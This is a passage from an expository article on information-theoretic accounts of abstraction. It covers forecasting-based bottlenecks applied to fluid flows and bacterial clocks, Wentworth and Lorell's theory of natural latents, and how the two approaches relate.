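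One possible solution, suggested in the appendix by Lang and colleagues, is to look for plateaus, which are ranges of distance over which the relevant information hardly changes. In the telephone example, suppose the players now get the first toss wrong one time in 100,000, and still get the second wrong one time in ten. The first player's whisper carries 1.53 bits about the original message. The twentieth player's and the hundredth's each carry about 1 bit, because the second toss has been lost and the first is almost intact. By the 100,000th player only 0.01 bits are left, and in the limit nothing survives. But everyone between the twentieth player and the hundredth has reason to use the same summary, the first toss. The speed of the gear might have a plateau that covers a room or a factory. The speed would then be a natural summary for minds within that range, and nobody would have to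 choose one exact distance. Whether most everyday objects have clear plateaus is an empirical question, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend smoothly into one another.

Distance is a sensible criterion for minds that deal with objects from outside, but some people work with an object's details up close. A mechanic looking for a crack in one tooth of a gear needs details that hardly anyone across the room could use. Sometimes the details also have effects far away. A commenter on Wentworth's 2020 post brought up row hammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapidly reading one row of cells disturbs the electric charge in neighboring rows and can flip the bits stored there. Normally, a programmer can ignore the charges and think only about the bits, but an attacker exploiting row hammer can make the exact charges matter to someone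 on the other side of the world.

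## Atmospheric flows and bacterial colonies: the system's own future as relevance variable

A system's own future can also serve as the relevance variable, because its present state carries information about its later states. Minds with very different goals all have to predict what happens next, so the future seems at least as good a choice of Y as the distant surroundings.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, defined the predictive information of a time series as the mutual information between its past and its future. Pure noise contributes nothing to it because, as *Predictive Information* explains, any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the length of the series cancels out. For example, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin have 1,000 bits of entropy and 2,000 tosses have 2,000, so the first thousand tosses share no information with the second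 thousand. If the coin's bias is unknown, past tosses help predict future ones because they reveal the bias. The predictive information then grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. Bialek and colleagues found this logarithmic growth whenever the series allows an observer to learn a model with a finite number of parameters.

Predictive information is a single number, and it leaves open which features of the past are useful. Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby used the bottleneck to find them in 2009. Their past-future information bottleneck, as Chung and Tiomkin describe it in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck* (2026), compresses the past inputs to a linear system while keeping information about its future outputs. (With the whole past as X and the whole future as Y, the summary at large β would consist of the causal states of computational mechanics.)

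### Compressing the present to forecast the future

Matthew Schmitt, Maciej Koch-Janusz and colleagues extended the idea to noisy systems in general in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*. They wanted to replace a complicated system with a simple model. Such a model needs an encoder that compresses the present state, a rule that moves the summary forward in time, and a decoder that turns the result into a forecast. Optimizing all three at once is very hard. But if mutual information measures the quality of the forecast, one can choose the encoder first and ignore the other two, because no later processing can recover information that the encoder discarded. The encoder then has to minimize

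I(H_t; X_t) − β I(H_t; X_{t+Δt}).

X_t is the state of the system now, X_{t+Δt} is its state after a delay Δt, called the horizon, and H_t is the summary (T in the earlier examples). The delay must be nonzero, because with Δt = 0 the relevance variable would be X itself, and using X itself gave no abstraction of the recordings.

The solution depends on the transfer operator, which takes a probability distribution over the system's present states and returns the distribution Δt later. It works like the magnet's transfer matrix, but steps between moments in time instead of rings of atoms. Its left eigenfunctions are functions of the state. The gap between each one's expected value and its long-run average shrinks by a constant factor over each interval, and the slow eigenfunctions are those whose gap shrinks very little.

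One example is a particle that random kicks push around a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. It moves constantly within its valley but rarely crosses the ridge. The slowest eigenfunction is roughly +1 in one valley and −1 in the other, and changes smoothly across the ridge. Knowing which valley the particle is in helps predict its position far into the future, while knowing its exact position within the valley soon stops helping.

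Schmitt and colleagues proved that when β is just large enough for the summary to keep anything, the best encoder is approximately

p(h|x) = p(h) · exp(β e^{λ₁Δt} φ₁(x) f₁(h)) / N(x).

Here φ₁(x) is the value of the slowest eigenfunction in state x, and e^{λ₁Δt} is the fraction of it that remains at the horizon (λ₁ is negative). The factor f₁(h) measures how strongly the label h responds to φ₁, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The encoder depends on the state only through φ₁, so under strong compression the summary tracks the slowest mode.

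The proof assumes that the dynamics are memoryless, meaning that the probabilities of future states depend only on the present state. It also assumes that the system has settled into a steady state and that its slowest modes decay at distinct rates. If the steady state has no net currents (equilibrium), the summary starts with the slowest mode alone. Otherwise a little of the second mode can mix in, but its contribution shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

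In the equilibrium analysis, mode n can enter at β = e^{−2λₙΔt}, which is one over the square of the fraction of its strength that survives over the horizon Δt. The same rule gave the thresholds for the typist's transcript and the magnetization. In the two-valley simulation, the first two modes entered at β of about 1.1 and 1.8, so they must have kept about 95 and 75 percent of their strength.

Near the first threshold, the summary is mostly noise because the label depends only weakly on the state. Schmitt and colleagues get a usable variable by replacing the random label with the most likely label for each state.

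They also split each valley into two smaller ones to test how many labels are useful. With weak kicks, two labels carried roughly 1 bit about the future, four carried roughly 2 bits, and further labels added almost nothing. Strong kicks quickly erased the information about which smaller valley the particle had started in, so two labels captured nearly all the information about the future. The landscape and the noise determined the number of useful labels.

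### Eddies on film

To test the method on a much larger system, Schmitt and colleagues used an existing dataset of simulated fluid flow past a disk. At high enough speed, eddies peel off alternately from the two sides and form a regular trail called a von Kármán street. The state consisted of the two velocity components at each point of a 300 by 150 grid, or 90,000 numbers, and the summary could contain only two numbers. They trained a neural network on an approximate version of the objective, since an exact solution would require the full probabilities of every future state.

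The two numbers traced a nearly circular path at the frequency of the eddies. This is expected, because the slowest mode of this flow is an oscillation, which takes two numbers to describe. The researchers then worked out how each point of the flow affected the summary and compared the result with the slowest mode from a standard method for linear dynamics. The two patterns matched closely, so the network had found more than a quantity that oscillates at the right rate.

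They repeated the test on two YouTube videos, one of dyed water flowing past a cylinder and the other a satellite film of clouds streaming past Guadalupe Island, off the coast of Mexico. The satellite film has only 62 frames and covers less than one full oscillation, but the network still recovered an oscillation with the expected symmetry. The film is weak evidence by itself because it can't show that the pattern repeats, but it is more convincing alongside the simulation, where the right answer was known.

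### Bacterial clocks

The cyanobacteria experiment was harder than the eddy case, where physicists already knew what to look for. These bacteria have an internal daily clock that depends on three proteins, and a fluorescent marker makes each cell glow more or less brightly as its clock advances. Schmitt and colleagues received videos of ten colonies, with one frame per hour, but were not told how the experimenters had treated them.

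A single frame can't show whether a cell is getting brighter or dimmer, so they defined the state as a pair of images three hours apart. The prediction horizon was eight hours. A two-number summary captured almost as much information as larger summaries did. For each colony, this summary moved around a loop, and the loops differed noticeably in size.

Going back to the images, they saw that the colonies with large loops glowed and dimmed almost uniformly, while those with small loops were patchy. They measured this with a synchronization order parameter, r, which treats each pixel as the hand of a clock and averages the hands as arrows. The length of the average arrow is r, which is 1 if all the hands point the same way and 0 if they point in all directions equally. The colonies fell into two groups, with high and low average r, which matched the groups with large and small loops.

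They learned only afterwards that the experimenters had varied the concentration of theophylline, a chemical that controls how much of a clock protein the bacteria make. The two groups corresponded to different concentrations. This is good evidence that predicting the future can reveal a variable that nobody specified beforehand, although ten colonies is a small sample and a person had to work out what the size of the loop meant. In a simulation of coupled clocks, the loop size also tracked r, which supports the interpretation.

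### When the horizon changes the ranking

The analyst still has to choose Δt. In a memoryless system at equilibrium, with every variable recorded accurately, the choice does not affect the order in which modes enter. A slower mode decays less than a faster one over any horizon, so it enters at a lower β. Real recordings are rarely that complete and accurate, and measurement errors can change the order.

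Suppose a buoy reports every hour whether the wind blows toward or away from the shore and whether a warm current is present. The wind reading is always right, and the wind reverses with a probability of 5 percent each hour. The current changes with a probability of only 0.5 percent each hour, but its sensor is wrong one time in ten. The wind and the current are independent, and each is equally likely to be in either state. X is the present report and Y is the report Δt hours later.

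The wind's correlation with its later value is 0.9 to the power Δt. For the current it is 0.64 × 0.99 to the power Δt, where 0.64 comes from the sensor errors in the two reports. Each bit enters the summary at one over the square of its correlation:

| Horizon | β at which the wind enters | β at which the current enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.23 | 2.49 |
| 3 hours | 1.88 | 2.59 |
| 12 hours | 12.5 | 3.1 |
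| 48 hours | 24,700 | 6.4 |

The order reverses at a horizon between four and five hours. A sailor planning the next hour and a fisherman planning the next day would keep different bits of the same report if they had to compress it heavily. With a perfect sensor, the current would come first at every horizon. An observer who remembered several past reports could correct some of the sensor's errors, and would put the current first from a somewhat shorter horizon.

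The choice of horizon matters much less when the time scales are far apart. At β = 10, every horizon from 11 to 70 hours gives a summary that keeps the current and ignores the wind, so observers can choose different horizons in that range and still track the same thing. The range is a plateau in time, like the plateaus in distance that might make a gear's speed a natural summary within a factory. Snapshots from anywhere in the range also carry much the same information about the current, which is close to the redundancy that natural latents require.

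Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, give a similar condition for simulations of molecules. A molecule typically stays close to one shape for a long time before switching to another, and chemists want to identify these long-lived states. Wang and Tiwary let Y be the state the molecule will be in after Δt, ignoring its exact configuration. They start with arbitrary state labels, train the bottleneck, relabel each configuration with its most probable state after Δt, and repeat until the labels stop changing. Some of the original labels disappear in the process. Wang and Tiwary expect the final labels to depend only on the molecule's dynamics and Δt.

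Δt sets the time resolution of this method, which does not capture processes that finish within Δt. Wang and Tiwary recommend a Δt longer than the slowest fluctuations within a state and much shorter than the time between the switches of interest. One can check the choice by testing whether other values change the results. Schmitt and colleagues did this for the bacteria, and their results stayed the same.

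If a molecule has several levels of organization, different horizons Δt can select different levels. *Graph Neural Network-State Predictive Information Bottleneck (GNN-SPIB) approach* (2024) reports that the number of long-lived states generally falls as Δt grows. A chemist studying microseconds and one studying milliseconds could therefore correctly count different numbers of states in the same molecule.

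Many systems have no clear gap. Schmitt and colleagues mention climate and ecosystems, where many overlapping processes run at different speeds. The thresholds for successive modes then lie close together, so small changes in Δt or β can change how many modes the summary includes.

In an oscillating system, the best encoding can change with the forecast interval. If one wants to predict only the position of a lightly damped mass on a spring, its present position matters most for predicting half a swing ahead, but its present velocity matters most for predicting a quarter of a swing ahead. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, studied a randomly driven spring and found that the best encoding varied with the forecast interval even when Y included both position and velocity. This doesn't contradict the fixed order at equilibrium,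 because the spring's position and velocity keep cycling even in the steady state.

### What to record, and how hard to compress

The choice of recorded variables can matter more than the horizon. Schmitt and colleagues cropped the bacterial videos to the interior of each colony, because otherwise the colony's exponential growth dominated the results. Growth is also part of the colony's future, and it would matter most to someone worried about contamination. The method therefore found synchronization partly because they chose to look at the interior.

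Leaving out variables can also break the assumption that the system is memoryless. The Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection, has three variables. If an observer records only one, the best forecast uses past values as well as the present one. Schmitt and colleagues found that about six successive readings were enough to make up for the missing variables in their simulation. With too few readings, the bottleneck still finds whatever best predicts the future from the data it has, but the result need not be a slow mode. The same is true of a system that has not reached its steady state, such as one that has just been disturbed.

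A single-number summary of the Lorenz system tracked the slowest mode under strong compression (small β). At larger β it no longer did, and instead stayed nearly constant between occasional large jumps. Limiting the summary to one number was therefore not enough to make it track the slowest mode. For the flow past the disk, β was set to ten million, so the compression came from the two-number limit, and the summary still matched the slowest mode. That flow is nearly linear and has one dominant oscillation, which probably made its summary much less sensitive to β.

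### A good forecast may not be a good state

The objective rewards a summary for predicting the full system's future once, but doesn't require that the summary can be updated from moment to moment without looking at the system again. People usually want both from an abstraction. For example, a physicist who knows a planet's position and velocity can compute them for next week, then use the results to compute the week after.

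In the two-valley example, the full system is memoryless but the label is not. Suppose the particle is in the right valley now. If it was in the left valley a moment ago, it is probably still near the ridge and may well cross back. If it was already in the right valley, it is probably farther from the ridge. The previous label therefore helps predict the next one even when the current label is known. Adding labels doesn't steadily reduce this dependence on the past, which in the simulation was stronger with four labels than with two.

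Schmitt and colleagues found a related mismatch in a simulated wave under a periodic force. As few as two numbers held essentially all the information about the future, but they jumped irregularly. It took three numbers to represent the shape of the motion without tearing it, and four to get simple linear equations, which were the easiest to calculate with.

Chung and Tiomkin show that the problem can be more serious for linear systems. They describe a system by a table that lists how much an input at each past time affects the output at each future time. If the system's rules don't change over time, this effect depends only on the delay between input and output, so many entries of the table must be equal. For example, a push two seconds ago affects the position two seconds from now as much as a push one second ago affects the position three seconds from now, because the delay is four seconds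 in both cases.

The standard past-future bottleneck compresses this table but treats every entry as free to vary, so the compressed table generally breaks the equalities. No linear system with an internal state, however large, could produce a table that breaks them. The compressed table contains as much information about the future as possible for its size, but running it as a model requires first finding a linear system that approximates it, which loses some of that information.

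Chung and Tiomkin instead search only among tables that satisfy the equalities. They tested this on two masses joined by springs, with seven steps of past and seven of future. The unrestricted table has 196 free entries and the restricted one has 52. After converting both results into working models, they compared the predicted motion with the true motion on five random sequences of pushes:

| β | Typical error, standard bottleneck | Typical error, restricted bottleneck |
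|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 8.33 | 1.59 |
| 2.40 | 5.65 | 1.36 |

The restriction reduced the information only slightly, since the restricted tables came close to the theoretical best at each level of compression. So in this small example, a summary can be both nearly optimal and usable as a state if one looks for both. Chung and Tiomkin have not yet extended the method to nonlinear systems, which include most of the systems that people form everyday abstractions about.

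## Repeated coin flips: a natural latent defined without a relevance variable

Every bottleneck so far had one variable to compress and another to predict. The distant surroundings and the system's own future are good choices for the variable to predict, but somebody still has to choose them. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* treats all the observed variables alike and looks for information they share, with no relevance variable and no β.

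### Two agents with the same forecasts

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, producing two batches, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the batches, and the two models agree on the probability of every possible pair. No record of the tosses could therefore be evidence for one model over the other, but the models may use different variables to explain the tosses. Alice's might include the coin's bias, while Bob's might include a detailed description of the coin's shape.

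Both are latent variables, meaning unobserved variables that a model posits to explain what people observe. Formally, a latent Λ is any rule P(λ|x) that gives the probability of each value of Λ for each possible set of observations x. Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures.

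They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob uses. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, a choice on which the whole theory depends.
- Each agent's latent fully explains the correlation between X₁ and X₂.

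Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as far apart in space or time, as in Wentworth's earlier work on information at a distance, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent has to satisfy two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows Λ, so P(x₁,x₂|λ) = P(x₁|λ) P(x₂|λ). The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that the two variables still share given Λ.
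- Redundancy: each variable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the number of bits of Λ still missing given only one variable.

A latent is approximately natural if these errors are small.

For example, suppose two notebooks each list 20 fair coin tosses. The first 10 are the same in both because the owners watched them together, and the last 10 in one notebook are independent of the last 10 in the other. The list of shared tosses is an exact natural latent because anyone can read it from either notebook, and the notebooks share no other information.

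Either condition alone is easy to satisfy. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, as *A visual guide to natural latents* points out, but it explains none of the correlation, so its mediation error here is 10 bits. A copy of the whole first notebook mediates perfectly, but somebody with only the second notebook would be missing 10 bits of it.

### Why any mediator determines any redundant latent

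The central theorem concerns two different latents. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

This follows because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), the two ways of computing Λ′, are also independent given Λ. But they always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

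Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between the two variables. Information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so the mediator also contains it.

The theorem degrades gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. The number of bits of Λ′ still missing given Λ satisfies

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If Λ left a lot of uncertainty about Λ′, and X₁ and X₂ could each resolve nearly all of it, then X₁ and X₂ would share a lot of information that Λ doesn't account for. The mediation error limits how much of that information there can be.

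Three properties follow for any natural latent Λ:

- It is the smallest mediator. Since Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it and must contain at least as much information.
- It is the largest redundant latent. Since Λ mediates, it determines every other redundant latent.
- It is unique up to relabeling. If two latents are both natural, each determines the other.

In the notebooks, a redundant latent can contain any of the 10 shared tosses but nothing else, while a mediator must contain all 10 and may contain anything else.

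### When translation is certain

If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem answers the original question immediately. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines hers.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this certainty. Bob may use any mediator, including the first batch, X₁, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can reveal nothing more about it. By the same reasoning, he may use the second batch, X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

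Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will remain usable when their theories are replaced. If a new theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and explains their correlation, a natural latent from the old theory will be a function of the new theory's variables.

The theorem guarantees that the function exists, but it doesn't show how to find the function or whether computing it is feasible. A reviewer of an earlier presentation, also called *Natural Latents*, notes that a mind with enough computing power might replace the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The catalogue would still determine whether something is a tree, so the theorem would hold, but somebody looking inside that mind might not find "tree" as a separate item.

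The theorem also doesn't imply that many minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that they will. A mind with limited bandwidth has a reason to keep the smallest summary that connects its observations, and a mind that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to track what many observations agree on. Both reasons lead to the natural latent if there is one. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that minds need to predict the chosen variables from one another, much as the bottleneck assumes that they need to predict Y.

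### The median of a thousand tosses

Wentworth and Lorell work through the coin example numerically, with a bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. For the redundant latent, they take the median of a batch of tosses, which is whichever side came up more often.

In rare cases the two batches have different medians, so the median of the first batch is only approximately redundant. Given the whole second batch, it has 0.058 bits of entropy left on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6 percent of the time, and the median then has up to 1 bit of entropy left.

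With a mediation error of 0 and redundancy errors of at most 0.058 bits each, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one redundancy error remains and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because knowing the bias exactly predicts a batch better than seeing another batch does.

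The median is not a natural latent, though, because it explains little of what the batches share. They have about 3.9 bits in common, and the median accounts for less than 1. Finer summaries of the first batch explain more, but are harder to recover from the second:

| Summary of the first batch | Bits missing given the second batch | Shared bits left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3.9 |
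| median | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| heads to the nearest tenth of the range | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

No row has small numbers in both columns. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias as an approximate natural latent for repeated tosses or die rolls, and the table shows how rough the approximation is when the bias must be rounded to be recoverable.

### When a natural latent exists

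An exact natural latent requires a deterministic constraint between the two variables, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given that shared value. Conversely, if two variables satisfy such a constraint and are otherwise independent, the shared value is a natural latent. In the notebooks, the constraint is that the first 10 tosses match.

Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so estimates from different chunks nearly agree. Because the molecules move chaotically, distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

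The variables can also be separated in time instead of space. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the positions, at two times, of the particle that random kicks push around a landscape with two valleys. The times are far enough apart that where the particle started within its valley no longer affects X₂. If it has a 1 percent chance of being in the other valley at the second time, the starting valley is a natural latent with a redundancy error of 0.08 bits and almost no mediation error. Wentworth and Lorell expect a similar result whenever part of a system's state almost certainly persists over an interval while the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

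Many pairs of variables have no useful natural latent. For example, two tosses of a coin of unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one toss gives very little information about the bias. The mutual information between the tosses is only 0.08 bits, so a latent that carries no information about them is about as good as any other.

Exact natural latents are also fragile. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates them to two older quantities. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and in 1975 Wyner measured the simplest variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once it is known. The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ is at least Gács and Körner's quantity and at most Wyner's, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

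For the notebooks, all three quantities are 10 bits. For Alice's letters over the noisy telephone line, where one letter in ten arrives wrong, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. Gács and Körner's quantity is zero because either letter can arrive as either letter, so the only rules certain to give the sender and receiver the same answer are those that give the same answer for every letter. If the line instead replaces just one letter in a hundred with a random one, the sender and receiver share 0.955 bits, but Gács and Körner's quantity is still zero and there is no exact natural latent.

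With more than two variables, all of them have to be independent given Λ, and each one alone has to determine Λ. A thousand single tosses badly fail the second condition, because one toss reveals little about the bias. A weaker redundancy condition requires only that Λ be recoverable from all the variables but one, and any 999 tosses give nearly the same estimate of the bias. But the error bound grows with the number of variables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the tosses into two large batches.

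A single natural latent can't capture information that only some of the variables share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives each subset of variables its own latent. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result about when two such systems of latents must agree.

### Latents that include randomness

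Wentworth and Lorell's original theory used a looser kind of redundancy, which required only that each variable add almost nothing about Λ once the other is known. The errors are I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁). Wentworth and Lorell call latents of this kind stochastic. Deterministic latents meet the stricter condition that each variable determines Λ.

A third batch of 1,000 tosses of the same coin is a good stochastic latent for the first two. Given any one batch, the other two are nearly independent, so the mediation error and both redundancy errors are equally small, about 0.21 bits each. But the first two batches don't determine the third, so it fails the strict condition by more than 700 bits.

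The bias has no mediation error, but its two redundancy errors are half a bit each. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains that a second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate of the bias and so adds half a bit of information about it, however long the batches are. The paper also finds that if X₁ and X₂ are jointly Gaussian and very strongly correlated, no latent can bring all three errors below about a fifth of a bit.

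These errors matter less when the variables share more information. A chunk of gas with 10²⁰ molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in 10¹⁰, so two such chunks share around 30 bits of information about it. An error of a fifth of a bit is under 1 percent of that. Relative to the information shared, the temperature of a gas is therefore a much better natural latent than the bias of a coin after 1,000 tosses.

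Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because one only has to find three variables that each mediate between the other two. Their drawback is that they are not unique. For example, the coin's bias together with the roll of an unrelated die is as good a stochastic latent as the bias alone. Two agents' stochastic latents must contain nearly the same information about the tosses, but neither has to be a function of the other. The March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* therefore claimed only that one agent could faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's.

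*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) shows that the strict version, which requires the latent to be deterministic, shortens the proofs and gives real uniqueness. This requirement might exclude many systems that have only a stochastic natural latent, but the paper conjectures that no such systems exist and that a good stochastic latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. This is easy to show in the exact case, where the noise can simply be removed.

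The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. While trying to improve its bound, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that one step could introduce an unlimited error. Their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports extensive numerical searches in which the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

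Lorell settled the question in August 2026 with the help of large language models. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gives a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other researchers soon cut the constant to 96 and extended the result to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many variables there are. They also showed that the constant must be at least 1.948.

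In the coin example, the third batch has a total error of about 0.62 bits, and the fraction of heads rounded to the nearest tenth has about 1.4 bits, a little over twice as much. A guarantee of at most 96 times the third batch's error would be useless here, since it allows 60 bits of error for variables that share only 3.9 bits of information. The theorem matters mainly for systems where stochastic latents have tiny errors.

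### Agents who almost agree

Everything so far assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the observations. Small errors in mediation and redundancy matter little, but small disagreements about the distribution can matter a lot. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

A random string of a million bits, X₁, goes into a channel, and the string X₂ comes out. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and produces unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

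The whole string is a natural latent for Alice, and the empty latent is one for Bob, with errors of about a billionth of a bit in each case. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because that much evidence would move either of them to the other's view. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Longer strings make this gap arbitrarily large, so no bound of the form "similar distributions have similar natural latents" can hold when similarity is measured by divergence.

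Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two distributions are intuitively very different, so a divergence of 50 bits may be a poor sign of closeness. But they are reluctant to give up the measure because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics. One reader questioned whether the sensitivity is a flaw, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another pointed out that abrupt changes are normal near phase transitions.

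The most convincing reply is that Alice and Bob would keep their two hypotheses about the channel separate. Consider the latent that equals the string if the channel copied it and is blank otherwise. Someone who sees only the input is missing at most 1 bit of this latent, namely whether the channel worked. The latent also explains essentially all of the correlation. Both facts hold whatever probability one gives to the channel working, so Alice and Bob could both use this latent and disagree only about whether it will be blank. If the channel doesn't change, a single message would settle that disagreement.

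*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) generalizes this idea. If a latent stays approximately natural over a mixture of models however the weights change, then it is approximately natural in each model. For example, if an investor averages several models of stock prices and "market conditions" remains a natural latent under any weighting, then every model must include market conditions. Adding a model that outputs random prices would break the condition. The string and the empty latent also fail to meet it, because each has an error of about 500,000 bits at even weights.

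Wentworth and Lorell also proved a limited guarantee in July 2024 for one construction, which builds a latent by redrawing each variable at random given the others. Two agents whose distributions are close approximately agree on what each value of this latent implies about the observations. The bound grows with the number of variables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. The guarantee also allows the agents to disagree completely about which values are likely, as Alice and Bob do about the channel.

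## Copies of a bit: when the choice of relevance variable stops mattering

One can compare the bottleneck with natural latents directly by compressing X₁ with X₂ as the relevance variable, then compressing X₂ with X₁ as the relevance variable. If X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent, the bottleneck finds it both times. If they have no exact natural latent, the two summaries differ, though the difference can be tiny.

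### From a natural latent to the bottleneck

Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ have an exact natural latent Λ, and we compress Xᵢ with Xⱼ as the relevance variable. Given Λ, Xᵢ gives no further information about Xⱼ, so two values of Xᵢ with the same Λ give the same forecast of Xⱼ. Two values with different Λ give different forecasts, because Xⱼ also determines Λ and so no value of Xⱼ can occur with both. By the merging rule, the minimal sufficient statistic of Xᵢ for Xⱼ is Λ for every i ≠ j.

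That settles the case of large β. At smaller β the bottleneck usually blurs the statistic, but here it doesn't. Any summary T of Xᵢ satisfies

I(T;Xᵢ) − β I(T;Xⱼ) = (1 − β) I(T;Λ) + I(T;Xᵢ|Λ).

The last term counts the bits in T about details of Xᵢ other than Λ. Those bits only raise the objective, so the best summary has none. The other term is lowest when T contains all of Λ if β is above 1, and when T is empty if β is below 1. The speech recording had the same threshold when it was its own relevance variable, but the summary kept everything, including the hum, when β was above 1.

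For the two notebooks that each list 10 shared and 10 private tosses, the bottleneck keeps exactly the 10 shared tosses at both β = 1.01 and β = 1,000. The result is the same if more notebooks list the same shared tosses, and if Y is several of those notebooks together.

This agreement has one gap. At β = 1 every partial copy of Λ ties, so a mind with room for only 5 bits does equally well with any five of the shared tosses. Two such minds could keep sets of five with no tosses in common.

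### From the bottleneck to a natural latent

On the bottleneck side, let S₁ be the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂, and S₂ that of X₂ for X₁. According to *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025), the ratio of P(x₁,x₂) to P(x₁)P(x₂) depends only on these two statistics, so S₁ and S₂ share as many bits as X₁ and X₂ do, though they may still be different variables.

If a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂ and a sufficient statistic of X₂ for X₁ coincide up to relabeling, their common value is a natural latent. It is redundant because it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. It mediates because X₁ and X₂ are independent given a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂.

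*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) shows that half of this condition is enough. If S₂ determines S₁, then X₂ also determines S₁, so S₁ is a natural latent and S₂ must coincide with it.

### Noisy copies

Let B be a fair bit, and let X₁ and X₂ be exact copies of it. Each copy is its own minimal sufficient statistic for the other, the two statistics are always equal, and B is the natural latent.

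Now suppose noise flips each copy independently one time in ten. The copies disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. Each copy is still its own minimal sufficient statistic, but knowing one now leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other. With exact copies, the bottleneck keeps the whole bit as soon as β passes 1, while here it keeps nothing until β reaches 2.44.

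Which copy an observer starts from matters more in this example than the choice of Y. The large-β summary of X₁ is X₁ itself, whether Y is X₂, a third noisy copy or B. An observer who starts from X₂ ends up with X₂, even if they use the same Y as an observer who starts from X₁.

More copies bring the observers together. Give each of them a block of noisy copies of the same B, and let each summarize the block by majority vote:

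| Copies in each block | Bits of B missing given one block | How often the two votes disagree | Bits of one vote missing given the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 18% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 5.4% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.7% | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.18% | 0.02 |

With nine copies in each block, the majority vote of one block is a good approximate natural latent. The blocks share 0.99 bits of information, and the vote accounts for all but about 0.006 bits of this. Someone who sees only the other block is missing about 0.015 bits of information about the vote.

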